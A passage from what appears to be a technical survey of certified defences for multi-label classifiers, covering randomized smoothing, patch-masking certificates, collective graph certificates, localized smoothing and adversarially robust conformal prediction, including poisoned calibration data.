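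The comparison came out the same way on MS-COCO and on NUS-WIDE, a set of Flickr photographs labelled with 81 visual concepts. Both experiments used k′ = 3 and k = 10. With k′ = 3, grouping the true labels can help only on images with at least four true labels, and images average 2.9 in MS-COCO and 2.4 in NUS-WIDE. On most images in both datasets, any benefit from joint bounds must therefore come from the false labels.

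### Choosing k, k′ and σ

A larger k′ raised all three scores on unattacked images but made them fall faster as the radius grew. With k′ = 1, a prominent object can take the only label on nearly every copy, leaving too few votes to rank the other objects. Allowing more labels per copy gives those objects votes, but it also lets the adversary change several labels on the same copy, which weakens the joint bounds.

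As expected, certified recall rose with k, the number of labels the classifier returns. Precision on unattacked images fell because more of the returned labels were false, but precision declined more slowly as the radius grew. F1 showed the same trade-off.

As usual, more noise (a larger σ) lowered all three scores without an attack but made them fall more slowly as the radius grew. The number of noisy copies made little difference once it was large enough, as did the error rate once it was small enough. But the VOC experiment used 1,000 copies, which is few for a certificate. Even a label that appeared on every copy could be certified only up to a radius of about 1.5, compared with about 2.2 for 100,000 copies.

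### False labels and unknown truth

Because the set always has k labels, precision is low for images with few true labels, even with a perfect classifier. When k = 3, for example, precision cannot exceed 33% on an image with one true label. On VOC 2007, an average of 1.4 true labels would limit precision to about 47%, so 31.3% is about two thirds of the maximum. On MS-COCO with k = 10, a perfect classifier would reach at most 29% even without an attack. Certified precision is therefore hard to compare between datasets or values of k, and recall is more informative when k is fixed.

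If the certificate guarantees that at least e of the k predicted labels are true, then at most k − e are false. It doesn't restrict which false labels appear, so they could include harmful ones.

The number e limits the total number of errors to at most d + k − 2e, because at most d − e true labels are missing and at most k − e returned labels are false. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, use this bound to certify a watermark, a string of bits hidden in a generated image. They treat each position as a label that is present when the bit is 1. Since they know how many bits should be 1, they can set k to that number and avoid unnecessary errors.

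Counting errors this way favours small sets for photographs. If an image has 1.4 true labels, MultiGuard's VOC result guarantees at most about 2.5 errors per image on average, but an empty set would make only 1.4 errors, all of them missing labels. The bound is more useful for watermarks, where about half of the bits are 1 and an empty set would miss all of the 1s.

The theorem holds for any set L, not only the set of true labels. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to recommender systems attacked by fake users, and lets L be either the items a user really likes or the items recommended without an attack. The second choice requires no true labels. For images, a defender could let L be the k labels predicted for the received input. If the certificate gives e = 2 for k = 3, at least two of the three labels were also in the smoothed classifier's set for the clean input,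 though those labels may not be true.

MultiGuard estimates lower bounds for labels in L and upper bounds for the rest, and its confidence level depends on L being fixed in advance. If the defender chooses L from the votes, they should either estimate the bounds from new noisy copies of the input or correct for computing both bounds for every label.

### Sets without a fixed size

MultiGuard does not cover classifiers that apply a threshold to each label's score. The simplest smoothed version of such a classifier returns each label that the classifier predicts for more than half of the noisy copies. A label with probability p above one half is certain to stay in this set up to a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), and a label with p below one half is certain to stay out up to σΦ⁻¹(1 − p). Unlike MultiGuard, this rule therefore controls false additions label by label. Jiang and colleagues use it as another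 way to certify watermark bits.

MultiGuard's joint argument gives no improvement when the base classifier can return any number of labels, because it relies on the classifier returning only k′ labels for each noisy copy. Without that limit, the label probabilities do not rule out a classifier for which one perturbation has the worst possible effect on every label at once. Such a classifier returns each true label in a half-space that the perturbation moves away from, and each false label in a half-space that it moves towards. These half-spaces can overlap freely, so every label reaches its worst-case probability under the same perturbation. Counting separate certificates is therefore the best one can do from the label probabilities alone.

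Doing better requires information about which labels occur together. Jiang and colleagues obtain it by calculating the share of bits that match the known watermark in each noisy copy. The smoothed score is the median of these shares, and an attack of size R can lower it no further than the share at quantile Φ(−R/σ). For R = σ, that is about the 16th percentile. In their tests with 30-bit watermarks, this method had lower certified error rates than both MultiGuard and separate majority votes, against both removal and forgery attacks. They attribute the advantage to correlations between bits, which separate votes ignore.

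A classifier cannot use this method directly, because it has no known string to compare its output with. The method also certifies a score rather than choosing a set of labels to return. *Center Smoothing* (2021) avoids the first problem by bounding how far the output can move from its value on the clean input. It can measure this change with the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the ratio of the intersection's size to the union's size. Both missing and added elements increase this distance. If {A, B, C} becomes {A, B, D}, the intersection has two labels and the union has four, so the distance is 0.5. The published experiment with this measure certified the overlap between bounding boxes, not between sets of labels.

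Exact verification needs no noise to determine which labels are safe. Mour and Drachsler-Cohen (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-label Neural Network Classifiers*, present MuLLoC, a sound and complete verifier that finds every label an adversary can neither remove nor add. MuLLoC classifies 96.84% of the labels with quick tests and the rest with integer programming. On convolutional networks for three image datasets, it took 23.22 minutes on average to classify all labels as robust or not. Even exact results for each label can undercount the survivors, because an adversary may be able to remove either of two labels but not both at once.

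For patch attacks, *PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies a separate yes-or-no answer for each label. Its certified precision is the guaranteed number of true positives divided by the sum of that number and the largest possible number of false positives. The denominator therefore depends on how many labels an attack could add, and no fixed k limits the score.

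## One perturbation against many labels

An adversary has to attack every label with the same altered input, so perturbations that each remove one label may be impossible to combine. MultiGuard's joint bounds use this fact, but they rely on the base classifier returning only a few labels for each noisy copy of the input. A defender can also strengthen the guarantee without limiting the number of labels, by tracking which perturbations might remove which labels.

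### Adding up separate worst cases

Let s_l(x̃) be 1 if the classifier is right about label l at the input x̃, and 0 if it is wrong. The number of labels that are certain to be right under attack is

min over x̃ in B(x) of Σ_l s_l(x̃).

Certifying each label separately and counting the successes gives at most

Σ_l min over x̃ in B(x) of s_l(x̃).

This sum can never exceed the true number, because at any single x̃, every s_l is at least its own minimum. The count of separate certificates is therefore valid but pessimistic, since it allows the adversary a different input for each label. The two expressions are equal only if a single perturbation does as much damage as all the separate worst cases together.

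Patch attacks show the difference most clearly, because a sticker can only be in one place.

### Masking out a patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) protects single-label classifiers by masking parts of the image. Its masks are spaced so closely that at least one hides the whole adversarial patch, wherever it is. The defence first classifies the image once under each mask and, if all the predictions agree, returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and classifies the image again with every mask in the set added as a second one. If all the two-mask predictions for one of these minority masks agree, it returns their label. If no minority mask passes this test, it returns the majority label.

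The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. To see why this is enough, let m be a mask that hides the patch. Any pair that includes m produces the same picture with or without the attack, so the classifier labels it correctly. A wrong label cannot be unanimous in the first round or in any second round, because m is one of the masks applied in each. If a wrong label has the majority in the first round, the correct prediction under m is in the minority, and it passes its second-round test because every picture in that test is masked with m.

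On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of images correctly without an attack and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The voting defences described earlier certified at most 43.5% for k = 1 at this patch size.

Masks have to be larger than the patch because a limited number of them must cover every possible patch position. With six masks along each side of the image and a 2% patch, each mask hides about 8% of the image. A mask this large can hide a small but decisive detail, such as the symbol that distinguishes one traffic sign from another. For this reason, PatchCleanser certified at most 4.8% of traffic-sign images with normally trained classifiers in Saxena and Verma (2026), *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. Training a ResNet-50 on images with pairs of these masks raised its certified accuracy from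 4.8% to 60.0%.

### One yes-or-no question per label

*PatchDEMUX* uses a single-label patch defence to protect the yes-or-no answer for each label. The experiments use PatchCleanser as this defence. One pass through the network gives all the answers for a given pair of masks, so 80 labels do not require 80 times the computation.

Let TP be the number of true labels that the defence certifies, FN the number that it fails to certify, and FP the number of absent labels that it fails to certify. Certified precision is TP / (TP + FP), and certified recall is TP / (TP + FN).

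Suppose an image has three true labels out of 80, and the defence certifies two of the three and 75 of the 77 absent labels. Certified precision is then 2/4, and certified recall is 2/3. For a whole dataset, the evaluation adds up the counts for all images before dividing.

So far, this only adds up separate worst cases. The location-aware version also records where a patch would have to be to threaten each label. Take an image with a dog, a bicycle and people, and suppose the patch can be in three positions:

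| Patch position | Dog | Bicycle | People | Labels at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | At risk | At risk | Safe | 2 |
| Top | Safe | Safe | At risk | 1 |
| Right | Safe | Safe | Safe | 0 |

Each of the three labels is at risk from an attack at some position, so certifying them separately guarantees none of them, and certified recall is 0. No single position puts more than two labels at risk, so at least one label remains correct under any attack, and certifying them jointly gives a certified recall of 1/3. This joint result is an overlap guarantee with e = 1.

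PatchCleanser can supply the entries for such a table with almost no extra computation. The proof above uses only pairs that include the mask hiding the patch. A label is therefore safe from every patch that fits under a mask m if the classifier predicts it correctly for m paired with each mask in the set. The defender counts the labels at risk under each mask and takes the largest count as the bound. The same procedure bounds the number of false labels that one patch can add.

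The label-by-label certificate extends to several patches if the underlying defence does. The location-aware version requires a single patch, because two patches could be at the bottom left and the top at the same time.

### What the patch certificates achieve

The main experiments used a vision transformer on about 41,000 MS-COCO images, with 80 possible labels, and about 5,000 VOC 2007 images, with 20. The patch covered about 2% of the image. The experiments measured average precision, which here is the mean precision over recall levels from 25% to 100%, obtained by varying the classifier's threshold.

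| Average precision | MS-COCO | VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Defence, no attack | 85.3% | 92.6% |
| Certified label by label | 41.8% | 54.9% |
| Certified with location | 44.9% | 56.0% |

The defence reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly, but its guarantees are much weaker than the clean results. At a certified recall of 50% on MS-COCO, location-aware precision was 56%. With an average of 2.9 true labels per image, that is about 1.5 guaranteed true labels and 1.1 possible false ones. Raising certified recall to 75% requires a lower threshold, so more absent labels can be predicted. Precision then fell to 26%, which allows about six false labels per image. *PatchDEMUX* attributes much of the gap between clean and certified results to masks hiding objects, since many objects in MS-COCO are small.

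Location added three points on MS-COCO but only one on VOC 2007. One likely reason is that VOC images have fewer labels. If an image has only one true label, there is no second label that the patch might be unable to affect along with the first.

The reported location-aware figures are still slightly pessimistic because they combine the position that removes the most true labels with the position that adds the most false ones, even when these positions differ. On MS-COCO, certified average precision is 46.0% against an adversary who only tries to remove labels and 49.5% against one who only tries to add them. Since the removal attack already uses one position per image, requiring the same position for removing and adding labels could raise the reported 44.9% by at most about one point.

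Guarantees weaken quickly as the patch grows. The following MS-COCO results are for a network without the additional training on masked images. That training added about seven points at a patch size of 2%.

| Patch size | Defence, no attack | Certified with location |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 85.7% | 51.2% |
| 2% | 83.8% | 38.0% |
| 8% | 80.1% | 19.7% |
| 32% | 70.0% | 6.2% |

With a 32% patch, each mask hides about 40% of the image, so two masks together can cover most of it. Accuracy is higher on unattacked images because it requires only the final prediction to be correct, while certification requires a correct prediction for every pair of masks.

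The defence is also slow. With 36 masks, the median time per image rose from 31 milliseconds to 5.7 seconds. Using 16 masks instead cut this to 1.9 seconds and lowered average precision by no more than about two points.

A better single-label defence would improve the multi-label results directly. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 13.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser from a single round of masking. Its masks cover every possible patch exactly c times, and if the predictions disagree, the defence returns a label that appears exactly c times. This rule alone does not guarantee the right answer. An adversary who controls the predictions wherever the patch is visible could leave one correct, so that the true label appears c + 1 times, and make a wrong label appear exactly c times. The reported gain therefore depends on a certification test that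 rules out this case.

### Dividing a budget across a graph

An adversary who can make many small changes, rather than one patch in one place, has to decide how to divide them. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for graph neural networks, which predict a label for every node of a graph. In Citeseer, a common test set, the nodes are 2,110 scientific papers, the edges are citations, and each paper has a list of zeros and ones showing which words it contains. Each node gets only one label, but as in multi-label classification, the adversary has to change as many predictions as possible with a single altered input.

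A two-layer graph neural network predicts a paper's label from its neighbourhood, meaning the paper itself and those at most two citations away, so changes elsewhere in the graph don't affect the prediction. Suppose three papers have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, and an ordinary certificate guarantees each prediction against up to two changes in its neighbourhood. If an adversary can make five changes in total, certifying each prediction separately guarantees none of them, because all five changes could fall in any one paper's neighbourhood. But the adversary needs at least three changes to alter one prediction and at least six to alter two, so at least two of the three predictions stay the same.

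In a real graph, neighbourhoods overlap, and one change may count against many predictions. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore let a computer search for the adversary's best allocation. Let b_m be the number of changes at node m, r the total budget, and p_n the smallest number of changes for which the ordinary certificate for node n fails. The variable t_n is 1 if the adversary breaks that certificate and 0 otherwise. The problem is to

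maximise Σ_n t_n, subject to Σ_m b_m ≤ r and, for every n, Σ_{m near n} b_m ≥ p_n t_n.

Subtracting the maximum from the number of nodes gives a collective certificate, the number of predictions guaranteed to stay the same. If the ordinary certificates come from randomized smoothing, this is the best guarantee possible from the label probabilities and the neighbourhoods alone.

These whole-number problems can take too long to solve on large graphs, so the experiments allow fractions. The adversary can then make half a change or break a third of a certificate. This only gives the adversary more options, so the guarantee remains valid. In the example with three papers, five changes break at most 5/3 certificates, which leaves at least 1.33. The number of surviving predictions must be whole, so it is at least two, as before.

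On Citeseer, the collective certificate raised the average certifiable radius for deleted words from 7.18 to 351.73 and took 0.29 seconds to compute. With a different ordinary certificate, which covers added words, it raised the radius from 17.12 to 971.36. These averages give extra weight to large budgets at which some predictions remain certified, so a typical paper does not tolerate 352 deletions in its own neighbourhood. The budget also applies to the whole graph of 2,110 papers, so 352 deletions is about one for every six papers. On Cora-ML, another citation graph, the collective certificate could guarantee half of the predictions against up to 39 deleted words, compared with six for separate certification.

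These gains depend on the adversary being unable to extend the neighbourhoods. An adversary who can add edges could connect any two papers, so the certificate must treat all nodes as possible neighbours. Limiting the number of new edges can restore some of the advantage. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers an adversary who adds false nodes, each with a limited number of edges. The defence deletes nodes and edges at random and takes a majority vote, so a false node often cannot influence its target. With false nodes equal to 5% of the Citeseer graph, certifying each prediction separately guaranteed none of them, while the collective certificate guaranteed 81.2%.

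### When every label depends on the whole image

In a photograph, every pixel can affect every label. Suppose ordinary smoothing gives "car" a certified radius of 0.4 and "bicycle" 0.3, and the adversary can move the image a distance of 0.5. Any perturbation of that length exceeds both radii, so it breaks both certificates at once. The collective count of certified labels is therefore zero, the same as the separate count.

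This does not show that one perturbation can remove both labels. The most harmful directions for "car" and "bicycle" may differ, and a certified radius contains no information about direction. In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) distinguish three quantities: the number of predictions that actually survive the worst single perturbation, the number whose certificates cover it, and the number certified separately. Each is at least as large as the next. When all the certified regions are balls of the same kind around the clean input, the last two are always equal, so any possible gain lies in the gap between the first two, which the certificates cannot measure.

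The location-aware patch certificate avoids this problem because its certificates fail at different patch positions. The labels need not depend on separate pixels, and its network also uses the whole image.

### Different noise for different outputs

Localized smoothing produces certificates that differ across parts of the input. It assumes that each output depends mainly on one region, as in image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. For each output, the defender adds little noise to the region that matters most and more noise elsewhere.

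Let s_d be the standard deviation of the noise on pixel d and q the probability of the predicted label. Dividing every pixel by its noise level turns this into ordinary smoothing with σ = 1. The usual certificate then guarantees the prediction against every change δ for which

Σ_d (δ_d / s_d)² < (Φ⁻¹(q))².

Changes to a pixel with little noise use up this allowance quickly, while changes to a noisier pixel use it up slowly.

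For example, suppose one output depends mainly on the left half of an image and another on the right half. Each gets noise with standard deviation 0.25 on its own half and 1 on the other, and both have q = 0.84, so Φ⁻¹(q) is about 1. If a and b are the sums of squared changes on the left and right, the first output's certificate fails when 16a + b ≥ 1 and the second's fails when a + 16b ≥ 1. A change of length 0.25 on one half can break one certificate. Breaking both requires a + b ≥ 2/17, or a change of length at least 0.34. At least one prediction is therefore safe up to 0.34, compared with 0.25 if the noise were 0.25 everywhere and q stayed the same.

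The defender finds the worst allocation with the same kind of optimization as for graphs, but changes to different regions now have different weights instead of counting fully or not at all. A graph network with strict neighbourhoods is the limiting case in which changes outside the neighbourhood have zero weight.

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on 100 images from the Pascal VOC segmentation set. They divided each image into 15 cells, each with its own noise pattern. In one comparison, certifying the pixels separately gave no guarantees beyond a radius of 0.45, while the joint optimization extended this to 1.15. With the same number of noisy copies per pixel, localized smoothing gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than uniform noise, except among the less accurate models. In one pair of settings, localized smoothing raised the average certified radius from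 0.24 to 0.25 and the overlap between predicted and true regions by 6.1 percentage points.

But 15 noise patterns require 15 times as many noisy images. With the same total of 153,600 images, uniform smoothing was better over most of the range. The segmentation network was local enough for the method to help, but not local enough to make up for the extra sampling.

On Citeseer, localized smoothing gave better results even with the same total number of samples. The researchers divided the graph into five clusters and added less noise to the clusters most relevant to each prediction. In some settings, accuracy was more than seven percentage points higher than with uniform noise. Linked papers often have the same label, so the defender already has a good idea which parts of the graph matter for a prediction.

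The noise pattern is harder to choose for labels that describe a whole photograph. A bicycle can be anywhere in the picture, so there is no fixed region where the defender should add less noise for the label "bicycle". The defender could locate the bicycle first and then choose the noise, but the adversary could interfere with that search, and the certificate would have to account for that interference.

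## Coverage of conformal sets under attack

MultiGuard and the patch defences certify how many labels are still predicted correctly when a given image is attacked. The coverage guarantee of a conformal set instead applies to random inputs and assumes they are clean. Maintaining coverage under attack generally requires larger sets.

### How an attack breaks ordinary coverage

In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) measured how far coverage falls under attack on CIFAR-10. They used half of the 10,000 test images to calibrate a ResNet-110 for 90% coverage, with a score based on the probability the network assigns to a label. They attacked the other half with projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels step by step to make the prediction worse, while keeping each image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.125 from the original. The prediction sets contained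 the true label for 27.27% of the attacked images. On ImageNet, with a distance of 0.25, coverage was 38.02%.

Coverage falls because the threshold is set using clean images, while the attack lowers the true label's score. In the first section's example, nine of the ten calibration scores reach the threshold of 0.41. If an adversary could lower every score by 0.2, only seven would still reach it.

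### What robust coverage requires

Robust coverage requires that, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction set contains the true label for every input in the ball around the clean one. The meaning of this guarantee depends on the order of events. The calibration examples and the clean test case (X, Y) come from the same source, and the defender computes a threshold. The adversary then sees X and Y and replaces X with any X̃ in B(X). The defender receives only X̃ and returns a set.

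Knowing the network's weights, the calibration data, the threshold and the true label does not help the adversary, because the condition covers every input the adversary could choose. Only the noise in some smoothing methods may have to stay secret, as noted earlier.

The coverage probability is taken over the calibration data and the clean test case, plus any noise used in estimation. The guarantee therefore assumes that the adversary cannot choose the clean test case. An adversary who can decide which photograph to submit could look for one whose prediction set omits the true label even without any alteration, and at 90% coverage this is true of about one photograph in ten.

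*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) puts "for every perturbation" outside the probability. Read literally, this applies the same perturbation to all images, which is a weaker condition than allowing a different one for each image, as the earlier example of brightening and darkening showed. The proof still establishes the stronger condition, because it compares the clean and attacked versions of each image separately.

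### The conservative set

The defender wants to know which labels the ordinary set would have contained for the clean input, but has only the received input x̃. The reversed ball B⁻¹(x̃) is the set of all clean inputs that the adversary could have turned into x̃. For each label l, the defender finds the best score over these candidates,

s̄(x̃, l) = max over x in B⁻¹(x̃) of s(x, l),

and returns the conservative set, which contains every label whose best score reaches the ordinary threshold q:

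C̄(x̃) = { l : s̄(x̃, l) ≥ q }.

The central lemma is that C̄(x̃) contains every label in the clean set C(x), whichever x̃ the adversary chooses from B(x). If a label l is in C(x), then s(x, l) ≥ q. Since x̃ is in B(x), the clean input x is in B⁻¹(x̃). The maximum of s(·, l) over B⁻¹(x̃) is therefore at least s(x, l), which is at least q, so l is in C̄(x̃).

The calibration data are clean, so the clean set C(X) contains the true label Y with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, the conservative set contains Y for every X̃ in B(X), so robust coverage is also at least 1 − α. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) prove the result in this form for any kind of ball. The defender can replace the exact maximum with any upper bound and keep the guarantee, although a loose bound adds unnecessary labels.

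Suppose the threshold is 0.41 and the defender receives a photograph that scores cat 0.55, fox 0.36, dog 0.06 and rabbit 0.03. The ordinary set is {cat}. If a certificate shows that each score is within 0.08 of the clean photograph's score, the clean scores are at most 0.63, 0.44, 0.14 and 0.11, so the conservative set is {cat, fox}. The clean photograph could be the one from the first section, with cat at 0.47 and fox at 0.42. If the animal is a fox, the conservative set still contains the true label.

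The defender cannot tell attacked inputs from clean ones, so clean inputs get enlarged sets too, and their coverage exceeds the target. On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that coverage of clean images rose steadily with the radius.

### Reversing the adversary's changes

For an ℓ2 ball, B⁻¹(x̃) is the ball of the same radius around x̃, because distance is the same in both directions. B and B⁻¹ differ when the adversary can make a change but not undo it.

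Suppose an adversary may delete one word from a film review. The clean review is "this film is not good", and the defender receives "this film is good". To find the possible clean reviews, the defender has to try inserting words at each position in the received text, and one of the results is the original review. Deleting words from the received text could produce "film is good" or "this film is", but never the original, so the proof of the lemma would fail.

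The number of possible edits can also differ greatly between the two directions. The original review has five words, so there are five ways to delete one. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 150,000 ways to insert one into the received text. Scoring them all for every new review would be slow. The defender can avoid this by considering the adversary's changes during calibration, when the clean inputs are known.

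### Enlarging the sets or lowering the threshold

For each calibration example, the defender computes the lowest score an attack could give the true label:

s̲(xᵢ, yᵢ) = min over x̃ in B(xᵢ) of s(x̃, yᵢ).

Applying the usual rule to these scores gives a lower threshold q̲. The defender then scores each received input as normal and returns every label whose score reaches q̲. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski point out that this calculation uses the forward ball B. In the film review example, it needs only the original text and its five deletions.

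The proof uses the counting argument from split conformal prediction. The worst-case scores of the calibration examples and the clean test case are exchangeable, because the same calculation produces all of them. The worst-case score of the test case, s̲(X, Y), is therefore at least q̲ with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the set contains Y for every X̃ the adversary can choose from B(X), because the score of Y at X̃ is at least s̲(X, Y).

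Lowering the threshold usually takes less computation than enlarging sets at test time. With 1,000 calibration images, it requires computing 1,000 lower bounds once. Enlarging sets requires an upper bound for every label of every new image, which means 1,000 bounds for a single ImageNet image. However, the threshold used with enlarged sets comes from clean scores and does not depend on r, so the defender can change the radius without recalibrating.

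Both methods have robust coverage of at least 1 − α, but the lemma that no input loses a label from its clean set applies only to enlargement at test time. Suppose attacks barely change the scores of most calibration images, and the worst-case calculation lowers the threshold only from 0.41 to 0.38. On an unusually sensitive new image, an attack can reduce the true label's score from 0.45 to 0.30. If the defender has only lowered the threshold, the label drops out of the set. The conservative set keeps it, because 0.45 is one of the possible clean scores.

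### Randomly smoothed conformal prediction

Searching every input in the ball is infeasible for a large network, so the defender needs a bound on how much a score can change within it. Gendler and colleagues used randomized smoothing to obtain such a bound, in the first conformal method with a guarantee against adversarial inputs. Lower scores are better in their paper, so its inequalities are reversed relative to those here.

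The method starts with any score between 0 and 1 and averages it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Call this average p(x, l). By the smoothing bound from the first section, Φ⁻¹(p(x, l)) changes by at most r/σ when the input moves a distance of at most r. If t is the ordinary threshold for the averaged score, the defender returns every label with

Φ⁻¹(p(x̃, l)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(t) − r/σ.

Because the allowance r/σ is the same for every image and label, enlarging the sets and lowering the threshold give identical results here.

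For example, let t = 0.60 and r/σ = 0.5. Since Φ⁻¹(0.60) ≈ 0.25, the new threshold is Φ(0.25 − 0.5), or about 0.40. If a received image has averaged scores of 0.52 for cat, 0.43 for fox and 0.05 for dog, its ordinary set is empty and its robust set is {cat, fox}.

If the base score is the network's probability for each label, the averaged scores of an image also add up to one. This limits how many labels can reach the threshold:

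| r/σ | Threshold | Largest possible set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1 label |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 2 labels |
| 1 | 0.23 | 4 labels |
| 2 | 0.04 | 24 labels |

A larger σ reduces the allowance r/σ, but it also lowers the scores of the true labels. On CIFAR-100, Gendler and colleagues got the smallest sets when σ was twice r, as in the example. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but networks trained without noisy images often produced large, uninformative sets.

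In their experiments, smoothing restored most of the lost coverage without changing the threshold. With networks trained on noisy images and smoothed scores, ordinary conformal sets had 86.78% coverage on attacked CIFAR-10 images and 88.12% on ImageNet. The attack was designed for smoothed classifiers, but a better one might lower coverage further. Lowering the threshold raised coverage slightly above 90% and added the proven guarantee. That guarantee holds for exact averages, but the original method estimated them from 64 or 256 noisy copies, without the correction for sampling error described earlier.

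### Auditing ordinary sets

A defender who needs small prediction sets may prefer to keep the ordinary ones and find out how much coverage an attack could remove. Gendler and colleagues gave a formula that estimates the worst-case coverage from the calibration scores. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* identifies a mistake in this formula that also appears in the 2024 paper by Zargarbashi and colleagues. The formula uses the calibration data both to set the threshold and to choose which coverage level to claim, but the conformal theorem applies only to a level fixed before the scores are seen.

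A defender can bound coverage under attack by counting how many true labels in a new labelled sample would still reach the threshold at the lowest score an attack could give them. If 780 out of 1,000 do, coverage under attack is at least about 75%, with 99% confidence. This calculation is valid for one radius chosen in advance. The bounds in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction* hold for all radii at once, so a defender can use them to see how coverage declines as attacks grow stronger.

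### Several true labels

Coverage is a yes-or-no measure, which suits images with one true label. When an image has several, the defender may care more about the share of them that the set misses. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the expected value of such a loss below α.

Let the set contain every label with a score of at least 1 − λ, so that a larger λ gives a larger set. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the share of calibration image i's true labels that are missing. The defender chooses the smallest λ for which

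(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The 1 in the numerator stands for the loss on the new image, which is unknown but cannot exceed 1. If the defender knew that loss, they could choose the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 images is at most α. Because the images are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new image would then also be at most α. The actual rule always gives a λ at least this large, and a larger λ cannot increase the loss, so the bound still holds.

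To make the guarantee robust, the defender replaces each loss with its worst case over the ball:

L̃ᵢ(λ) = max over x̃ in B(xᵢ) of the share of true labels missing at x̃.

This worst-case loss also never increases with λ, so by the same argument the expected share of missed labels is at most α even if an adversary attacks every image. When each image has one true label, the rule is the same as lowering the threshold in split conformal prediction.

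For example, with 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the losses may add up to at most 9. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5, they add up to 8.5 on clean images and 16 in the worst case. That threshold is low enough for clean images but not for the worst case. If 0.3 is the highest threshold that brings the worst-case total down to 9, it is the robust threshold.

Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) note that finding the worst-case loss is itself a certification problem. Joint certificates help when, for example, an adversary can remove either "car" or "bicycle" from a street photograph's set but not both. The worst-case loss is then 1/2, but certifying each label separately gives a loss of 1, which makes the defender lower the threshold further than necessary.

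More generally, if a certificate guarantees that at least e of d true labels remain in the prediction set under attack, the loss is at most 1 − e/d. With MultiGuard, the defender could calibrate k, the number of labels to return, instead of a threshold. MultiGuard's certified recall on VOC 2007 was 66.4% for k = 3 at a radius of 0.5, so the average worst-case loss was at most 34%. Reducing this bound to 10% would require a larger k or a better classifier.

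An expected loss of 10% can mean that every image loses a tenth of its labels or that a tenth of the images lose all of them. The rule also does not account for false labels.

### What robust coverage does not promise

Like ordinary coverage, robust coverage is an average over inputs and calibration sets, so it does not hold separately for each input or class. If a classifier always misses one class and all the attacked images come from that class, every prediction set will be wrong.

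Robust coverage also does not keep the set stable. Under the lemma, certain labels must stay, but the adversary can still influence the others. In the smoothing example with t = 0.60 and r/σ = 0.5, a label with a clean score of at least 0.60 is always in the robust set. A label with a clean score below 0.23 can never enter it, because the attack can raise the score to just under 0.40 at most. Whether a label in between appears may depend on the attack. In general, the conservative set for a received input contains the ordinary clean set and is contained in the conservative set that the clean input would get for a radius of 2r.

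The guarantee does not ensure a small set either, and it depends on r. Gendler and colleagues stress that coverage may fail if the adversary can make a larger change than the defender assumed, or if the clean test inputs differ from the calibration data.

### Poisoned calibration data

So far, the threshold has come from clean calibration data. An adversary who can alter those data can raise the threshold and so exclude true labels from the prediction sets even when test inputs are clean. In the example with ten scores, suppose the adversary changes the label of the image that scored 0.17 to one that scores 0.80. The threshold, which is the ninth-highest score, then rises from 0.41 to 0.58, and coverage falls from 82% to 73%.

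Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) protect the threshold the same way the conservative set protects against altered inputs. The defender considers every clean dataset the adversary could have turned into the received one and uses the lowest threshold any of them would give. The real clean dataset is one of these, so this threshold cannot exceed the clean one, and the resulting sets contain every label that clean calibration would have included.

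In the example, a defender who allows for one altered label assumes that one received score could be wrong by any amount. In the worst case, one of the nine highest should be near zero, so the defender sets the threshold at the tenth-highest received score, 0.41, which happens to equal the clean threshold. If nobody had altered the data, the same precaution would have lowered the threshold from 0.41 to 0.17.

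Allowing for k arbitrary changes therefore lowers the threshold by k ranks. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the ordinary threshold is the 901st-highest score. Allowing for ten changes moves it to the 911th, which corresponds to about 91% coverage instead of 90%. With only ten examples, allowing for two changes would require returning every label.

Zargarbashi and colleagues report these results for altered labels on CIFAR-10:

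| Labels altered | Ordinary coverage | Robust coverage | Robust set size, clean calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

Protection against a few false labels has little downside here. The drops in ordinary coverage are about two to four times as large as a shift of one rank per label would cause with the 100 to 150 calibration examples the paper mentions, so this experiment may have used fewer examples.

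An adversary that can alter the calibration images but not their labels can move each score only within certified bounds. The robust prediction sets grow with the number of images it can alter. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, they contained an average of 1.8 of the 10 labels if the adversary could alter three calibration images, and 7.3 if it could alter all of them.

The defender can easily combine the protections against poisoned calibration data and altered test inputs by comparing each label's best possible score with the lowered threshold. But this method assumes that the adversary only modifies existing calibration examples, so it does not cover added or deleted ones.

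### Poisoned training data

Poisoned training data cannot break ordinary coverage if the calibration data are clean and exchangeable with the test inputs, because the conformal theorem holds for any model. Poisoning can still make the sets much less useful. Scholten and Günnemann also describe an adversary who knows the calibration set and manipulates training so that the model does better on those examples than on new ones. This breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

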